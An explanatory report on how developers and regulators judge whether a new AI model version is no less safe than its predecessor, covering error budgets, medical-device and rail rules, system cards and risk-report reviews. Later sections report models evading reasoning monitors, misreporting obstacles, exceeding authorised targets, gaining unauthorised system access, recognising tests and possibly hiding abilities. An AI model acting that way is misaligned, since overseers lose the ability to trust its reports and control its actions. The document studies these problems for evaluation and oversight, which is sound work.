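With only one group, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful version in 92.7% of trials. With 32 groups, it did so more often, because avoiding false alarms across 32 tests requires stronger evidence for each alarm. Under the non-inferiority rule, even a version that had improved slightly in all 32 groups passed only 24% of the time with 512 cases per group, but almost always with 2,048.

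In another simulation, a developer tested 100 candidates on the same data and released any that passed. All were slightly beyond the tolerance, and each had only about a 4% chance of passing, but the developer released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Real candidates from one training run would behave more alike, so the figure would probably be lower. Dividing the 5% error limit by the number of candidates reduced harmful releases to 3.0% of trials. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing it once also kept the rate within the limit, and left the whole 5% for that test.

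In the experiments on handwritten digits, every upgrade failed because the test was impossible to pass. The tolerated loss was 3 percentage points per digit, but with about 36 images the allowance for uncertainty was 41 points, so a candidate had to beat its predecessor by 38 points. The predecessor was already right more than 90% of the time, so even a perfect model would have failed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reducing the allowance to 3 points would take about 6,700 images per digit. Their bound was very cautious, and a test designed for paired results might need fewer. Developers should check in advance whether any realistic version could pass.

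Returning to the predecessor needs no test, because the predecessor can't be worse than itself. This holds only if the developer has kept the exact old system, including its filters and instructions. The guarantee is also only relative, so if the predecessor was dangerous, the restored system will be too.

### A total allowance for harm

Zhang and colleagues mention two ways to limit drift but did not test them. The developer could keep a running total of the increases it has permitted, or compare every version with the same fixed reference.

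Capping the running total of increases across releases is impractical when harms are rare. If the assistant's developer allowed a total increase of 50% over ten releases, each release could add about 4%, since 1.04^10 is about 1.5. Ruling out a 4% increase requires observing about 15,000 harms, or almost six years of traffic, for each release.

A fixed reference works much better, because every version can use the whole margin of 1.5. Each test still needs about 150 harms and three weeks, however many releases came before. But the developer has to keep the reference running, and after two years its medical knowledge may be out of date. The developer could therefore run it in shadow mode, where users don't see its answers.

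The developer should also adopt a new reference whenever a version proves safer than the current reference. Otherwise, if one version halved the harm rate, the next could almost triple that lower rate and still be within 1.5 times the original. Proving that a version is safer takes about 58 harms, or 11 days, if it halves the harm rate, and about 11 weeks if it is 20% safer. A version that has only passed as "no worse" should never become the reference, because that would let the drift start again.

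### A total allowance for error

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* divides a fixed lifetime risk among an unlimited number of updates. It sets aside a small reserve for checking the reference and gives attempt number r a share of 6/(π²r²) of the rest. These shares add up to 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. A failed attempt also uses up its share, so a resubmitted update gets the next, smaller one.

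The table shows this schedule applied to the chat assistant, with a lifetime risk of 5%, a margin of 1.5 and 80% power when the new version is equally safe.

| Attempt | Permitted chance of error | Harms needed | Weeks of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 180 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 260 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 365 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 444 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.008% | 522 | 10.4 |

The requirement grows slowly, but 20 attempts would take about three years of testing. A yearly error budget, similar to Feng and colleagues' moving window, may be more practical. With five attempts a year and a 1% chance of error in each, every test would take about five weeks. The developer could then promise at most a 5% chance of an unacceptable release in any year. This is weaker than a lifetime promise but easier to keep.

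### Fresh test data

A total error budget doesn't help if the developer keeps reusing the same test cases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* gives an extreme example in which a new version copies the correct system's decisions on every stored case and approves everything else, so it passes the test perfectly but fails in use. More realistically, a developer adjusts each version until it does well on the stored cases, and the improvement doesn't carry over to new ones.

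The paper tested its method on two AI systems that make statistical decisions. One judges whether a drug is equivalent to a reference product, and the other decides whether a company should launch a new feature. Each was allowed to approve wrongly at most 5% of the time. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update meant to make the system approve more of the drugs or features that deserved approval. The method froze each update before testing it on newly generated cases in which approval would be wrong.

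Without any check, the rate of wrong approvals exceeded 5% at some point in all 20 drug runs and 12 of the 20 feature runs. With a fixed set of test cases, it exceeded 5% in four drug runs. It didn't exceed 5% in any feature runs, because the fixed set happened to include the situations in which the bad feature updates failed. With fresh cases and a shrinking error share, it never exceeded 5% in either kind of run.

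The method caused a modest loss of useful updates. The drug system reached 82% of the power available from ideally chosen safe updates, and the feature system reached 96%. In the feature runs, the method refused 30 updates, of which 28 had too high an error rate and the other two were barely acceptable.

These results are encouraging, but the task was much easier than testing the chat assistant. Wrong approvals were common enough to measure, and the developer could easily simulate thousands of new cases. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of case that the simulation includes. For the assistant, a live comparison automatically provides new conversations, but sets of known dangerous questions become less useful as tests as the developer trains against them.

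### Changes that need no new test

Some updates can't increase the harm, and a developer that can prove this saves both time and error budget. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* lists several kinds:

- The update cannot affect any decision, such as a change to the format of a report. The developer has to prove that the decision code is identical.
- The update only refers more cases to a human.
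- The system can still approve only where an already validated system would approve.
- The update replaces the language model, but software confines the new model to the same set of fixed procedures. The developer must already have shown that the error rate would be acceptable even if the system approved whenever any one of those procedures would.

The last argument is attractive because it covers even a complete change of model. It would apply to a medical assistant that could only choose among answers written by doctors, provided the earlier test had assumed the worst available choice for each question. It doesn't apply to an assistant that writes its own answers. The argument about referrals is also incomplete when the harm includes withheld advice, since a user with chest pain may be worse off if the assistant refuses to answer.

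*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions can differ in harm only where their outputs differ. If they disagree in 0.1% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and nobody has to check which version was right. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates in the main experiments passed without any human labels. The harmless updates that disagreed with their predecessors too often to pass this way needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled randomly chosen cases.

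A tolerance of 1 point is very large for a rare harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text. But the approach could work for the assistant's medical filter, which only decides whether to withhold an answer. If a compressed filter made the same decisions as the old one in 6 million conversations, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.5 per million on the share of changed decisions. The rate of extra harm could be no higher than that, and the check would take less than a day without any human review. A single changed decision would raise the bound to about 0.8 per million, and reviewers would have to start looking at the disagreements.

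Engineers should run this check even when a change seems minor. In Balachandran's experiments, storing a model's numbers less precisely had almost no effect on accuracy, but simplifying the model's final layer, also meant to save computing, reduced accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

### The cost of refusing good updates

A test with 80% power fails one in five equally safe versions. A strict error budget raises that failure rate unless the developer also lengthens the tests. On the schedule above, an equally safe version on its tenth attempt would have only a 17% chance of passing a three-week test.

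Users lose some convenience when a developer refuses a version that only writes better code, but refusing one that contains a safety fix causes harm. Suppose a new version halves dangerous medical advice, preventing 25 dangerous answers a week. It could pass the test for that harm in less than a week, but the developer also tests for dangerous advice about suicide, which occurs five times a week, and ruling out a doubling of that takes about ten weeks. If half of users stay on the predecessor during those weeks, they will receive about 125 dangerous medical answers that the new version would have prevented. If the new version then fails by chance, keeping the predecessor leads to another 1,300 such answers a year.

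Even if the new version doubled the number of dangerous answers about suicide, it would add only five a week. If the two harms are about equally serious, the developer should release the version immediately, without yet claiming that it is no worse on suicide.

The developer can often avoid this choice by releasing the fix separately from the rest of the upgrade. A new filter for infant doses is much easier to assess than a new model that includes the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tried blending the weights of the old and new models to keep some of the benefit. Blending kept 42% of the gain in a simulation designed to favour it, but was no better than the fully updated model in the digits experiment that trained on all ten digits.

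Returning to the predecessor doesn't help when the predecessor also has the fault. The developer can instead restrict use, as Waymo did on freeways. For example, the developer could send questions about infant doses to a poison control line until the fix is ready.

An exception for safety fixes is easy to abuse, since almost every release fixes something. The developer should therefore decide in advance which faults are serious enough to qualify, and release only the fix under the exception. The fix should still go through the full test afterwards and use its share of the error budget.

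## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

Several legal regimes require a replacement to be about as safe as its predecessor. None of the four in the table requires a company to count rare harms before making the change.

| Regime | What the new version is compared with | Usual evidence | Permitted worsening | Rare harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance of medical devices | A device already legally on sale | Laboratory tests, sometimes patient data | No general figure | Reported after sale |
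| US pre-agreed change plans for devices | Performance limits in the plan | Tests named in the plan | Set in each plan | Reported after sale |
| French metros and trams | The existing system or a comparable one | Hazard analysis, with outside review | None | Estimated by analysis |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A model whose risks were already judged acceptable | Benchmarks and risk analysis | Negligible differences in scores | Judged by argument, reported after release |

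### Medical devices in the United States

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Under section 513(i) of the Act, the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

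The Act doesn't define "as safe" with a number. The FDA may expect a certain sensitivity from a diagnostic device, but a harm that affects one patient in 100,000 almost certainly won't appear in a study of a few hundred people. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries once a device is on the market, but usually nobody knows how many times doctors used it, so the reports don't give a harm rate.

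The maker also chooses the predicate, which may be old and needn't be the best device available. Each newly cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next, so small losses can accumulate, as they do across AI releases.

When a maker updates its own software, it needs a new clearance only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides this first, and the FDA may later disagree.

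In 2019 the FDA proposed agreeing on changes in advance, and this became law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker describes the changes it plans, the tests it will run and the results an update must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, an update that follows it needs no new submission. Setting the required results in advance is close to fixing a margin before seeing the data. A fixed floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%, also limits drift in the same way as a fixed reference version. But the plan controls a rare harm only if it sets a limit for that harm.

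Section 515C also protects against drift. If a device has changed under such a plan, a later device can be compared only with the version the FDA cleared before those changes, so small losses under the plan can't become the next applicant's baseline.

### Updates cleared on stored data

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Its maker enrolled 900 patients in a trial at 10 primary care sites. Among patients with usable results, IDx-DR correctly identified 173 of the 198 who had the eye disease it screens for, or 87.4%.

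Later versions needed less new evidence. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, used the agency's decision summaries to trace the evidence behind successive devices in *The De Novo Pays the Toll* (2026). It reports that the FDA cleared IDx-DR v2.3 and a competitor's update, EyeArt v2.2.0, in 2022 and 2023 without data from any new patients. Their makers instead reanalysed data from their own earlier trials.

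For common errors, testing both versions on the same patients is a reasonable method, and it can be more precise than a new trial. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 25 of 198 patients with the disease, and each catches five that the other misses. The paired comparison rules out a loss of sensitivity larger than about 2.6 percentage points. If the new version were tested on 198 different patients and also missed 25, the comparison could only rule out a loss larger than about 5.5 points.

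Stored data are much less useful for detecting rare errors. If the update fails on an eye condition that affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 91% chance that none of the original 900 patients has it. A maker can also adjust its software until it does well on the stored images. According to Innolitics, EarliPoint, which helps diagnose autism, obtained two further clearances, in 2023 and 2025, using the same trial data.

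Some changes do require data from new patients. When the maker of AEYE-DS, another retinal device, added a handheld camera, it ran two studies with 679 patients, more than the 531 whose data supported the original clearance. Old photographs couldn't have shown how the software handled pictures from the new camera.

Makers of colonoscopy software, by contrast, have run clinical trials. GI Genius, the first system to help doctors spot polyps, had a randomised trial with 263 patients, and three later competitors had trials with between 841 and 1,359. Innolitics explains that these products need clinical trials because their makers claim a benefit, namely that doctors find more polyps. A company may therefore need a larger study to claim that its device helps patients than to claim that its update does no additional harm, although the second claim can take far more data to prove.

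Innolitics advises companies with competing devices to propose no more patients than the predicate's maker enrolled. The advice makes commercial sense, but if every company follows it, each new device will have less evidence behind it than the last, even if the FDA never decides that a smaller study is sufficient on its own merits.

### The French "at least equivalent" rule

French law requires a new or substantially modified metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as the existing system or comparable systems in service. Engineers call this rule GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". France has since applied a similar rule to automated road transport.

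"Globally" allows one risk to rise if others fall by more. For example, a new signalling system could be acceptable even if it caused slightly more door injuries, as long as it prevented enough collisions. This is a sensible way to reduce total harm, but it wouldn't protect a particular group, such as the small children in the chat assistant example.

The rule has no margin, so taken literally it would require an infinite sample. In practice, engineers compare the new system with the old one, function by function, instead of trying to prove the rule by counting accidents. They rely on past experience for the parts that haven't changed. For the rest, they analyse how the equipment could fail and how often. An independent body reviews the safety file before the system opens.

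This works for trains because engineers can often show that a new brake doesn't affect the doors. For the same reason, it would suit a filter added around an unchanged language model much better than a retrained model.

### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

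The reference must have been through the full risk assessment and been judged acceptable, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know it well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause a systemic risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
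- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer can skip evaluation by independent outside experts, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It must still report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

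A higher benchmark score counts against a model here because the benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous. Most new flagship models are more capable than their predecessors, so few should qualify. The category better suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model.

The benchmark condition could also turn into a no-detected-harm rule. If the two models answer separate sets of 200 questions and the reference gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points. A developer who read the code loosely could then call a model that scored 9 points higher "equal within the margin of error", and a shorter benchmark would allow an even larger gap. The word "negligible" counts against that reading, and under the code developers should allow for uncertainty, but it sets no numerical limit.

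A model's risk depends on its behaviour as well as its abilities. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour much more than its abilities, so capability benchmarks could easily have missed the change. The code covers changes in behaviour, but only known ones, and OpenAI recognised the sycophancy after release.

### Comparisons in system cards

Frontier developers publish most of their comparisons between versions in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) compares the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra.

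*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its main findings that both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The sentence gives no margin or confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the tests ruled out a meaningful increase in bad behaviour or were too small to detect one. If the old and new models each misbehaved in 4 of 200 test cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of their misbehaviour rates would still be about 3.2.

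"Similar" does not quite mean "no worse". OpenAI does not seem to have used the word to hide bad news, though, because it also reported several ways in which the new models were worse. Both left out known obstacles more often when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

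Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a bad sign. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the situations models face to get harder, so an unchanged score would mean that safety is getting worse in practice. That is plausible, particularly since the new model shows signs of recognising tests more often than its predecessor. But the scores alone can't show how much worse safety has become, if at all.

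The comparison for the previous release showed a much larger difference. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Detecting such a large difference takes few cases, because a model that overstepped 48% of the time would have about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten cases without doing so.

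A result of zero observed failures is hard to interpret as a rate, because even 1,000 cases without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. OpenAI seems to accept this, since six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the card's limitations to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

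OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, which came from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. This is good evidence about those requests but weaker evidence about ordinary use, since OpenAI's researchers found that scores on difficult prompts barely predicted whether live behaviour would later improve or worsen.

Outside testers can find regressions that the developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade biological security screening. With the system's outer filters off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had often refused, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

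Every variant with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so comparing the complete products would have shown no change, even though the model had lost one layer of protection. Developers should therefore compare the layers separately as well as together, because the loss of one layer can go unnoticed until another fails.

The regression was also large enough for a short test to find. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later.

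### A search through 481 million transcripts

Developers can search for rare harms on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

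Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

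Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one per 120 million, but that figure is not very useful because most of the transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack a real system. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan, the rate was about one in 47,000, or 2,500 times higher. This second figure is more informative about how Claude behaves when a test is accidentally connected to the internet.

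Four incidents are also too few to compare versions, especially since all four came from one partner's tests. But the search shows that a developer can screen hundreds of millions of records with automated tools when it has a strong reason to. The chat assistant's developer would need to screen about 150 million conversations to compare versions with a margin of 1.5.

### Harms that have never occurred

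Some of the harms that worry developers and governments most have never happened, such as an AI system helping someone kill thousands of people with a biological weapon. Comparing counts of these harms can't show whether a new version is worse than its predecessor, because both counts are zero. By the 3/n rule, two years without such a catastrophe rule out only a rate above about 1.5 a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 years, the developer would need 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

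Aircraft engineers already faced this problem with software whose failure could destroy an airliner. The usual target was at most one such failure in a billion flying hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record contributes. Suppose an assessor begins by treating all possible failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

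t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is one half, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. So a clean record supports a prediction only for a period about as long as the record itself, and any further confidence has to come from other sources.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence engineers offered, such as good development methods, experience with similar software, backup programs written by separate teams, and mathematical proof. They thought all of it useful, but none of it strong enough to support a figure of one in a billion. For example, a proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

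Suppose a new version of the chat assistant would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average. A three-week trial with all of the traffic would have a 99.4% chance of ending without a catastrophe, so the developer would learn almost nothing about whether the new version was more dangerous than the old one.

### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

Developers usually fill this gap by arguing that the model can't cause the catastrophe. They work out what a model would have to do, such as guide a beginner through making a weapon, and test whether it can do the hardest parts. The model's intentions hardly matter if it fails even when testers give it good tools and plenty of help.

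Testing for dangerous capabilities avoids the problem of rare events, because a capable model should succeed often. A model that could do one in ten hard tasks would fail 38 in a row only about 2% of the time. A few dozen failures can therefore be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, whereas a few dozen harmless conversations are almost no evidence that it is safe.

Finding tasks that are still hard enough is difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR couldn't use these tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on the model's mistakes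 in open-ended research and partly on the trend from earlier models.

A model might also hide what it can do, in which case failing a test wouldn't show that it lacks the ability. Even if it hides nothing, the argument that a model is safe because it can't cause harm stops holding as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of three new models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached it. OpenAI increased its monitoring and released the model, but from then on the company had to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are harder to test than a lack of ability.

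The improvement that makes a new version worth releasing can also mean that the best reason for believing its predecessor was safe no longer applies. Greater ability usually reduces ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose, but it can increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control even if every measured harm has become less common.

### Safety cases

When no single argument is enough, developers can combine several in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and railway engineers have used safety cases for decades. Developers divide the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which conclusions depend on each piece of evidence.

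Anthropic has written something close to this for the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions. In a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

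Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with experience from its earlier models, experiments that deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. The experience with earlier models is another form of the predecessor's record. Relying on it means assuming that the new model resembles the old ones, although Anthropic lists sudden changes in abilities and behaviour as a limitation of its argument.

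The strength of the combined case depends on whether the four kinds of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each kind is three times as likely to look good for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the four are independent, together they raise the odds of safety by a factor of 81. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make several of them look good at once, and the true factor might then be closer to 3. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

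### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July 2026 models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

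METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

An earlier review by METR (2026) had a similar result. It examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the evidence was inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because other tests had since shown that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

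METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the same model, relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't constantly cause serious trouble. By the 3/n rule, though, five weeks without a major incident are consistent with a rate of up to about 31 a year.

METR later had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its pace before AI tools accelerated it. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though with less confidence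 than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The developers' position is stronger than these criticisms may suggest. No amount of testing could show statistically that a one-in-10,000-year catastrophe had become no more likely, so a rule requiring such proof would block every release, including those that fix known faults. Anthropic also published its argument in enough detail for others to criticize, and gave METR private information that made its criticisms possible. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the models.

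But that agreement depended heavily on what the models couldn't yet do, so it doesn't automatically apply to a more capable successor. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, because of the cybersecurity incidents. A risk can rise and still be acceptable under an absolute limit, but a developer that has raised its own estimate can't also claim that its models are no worse than before.
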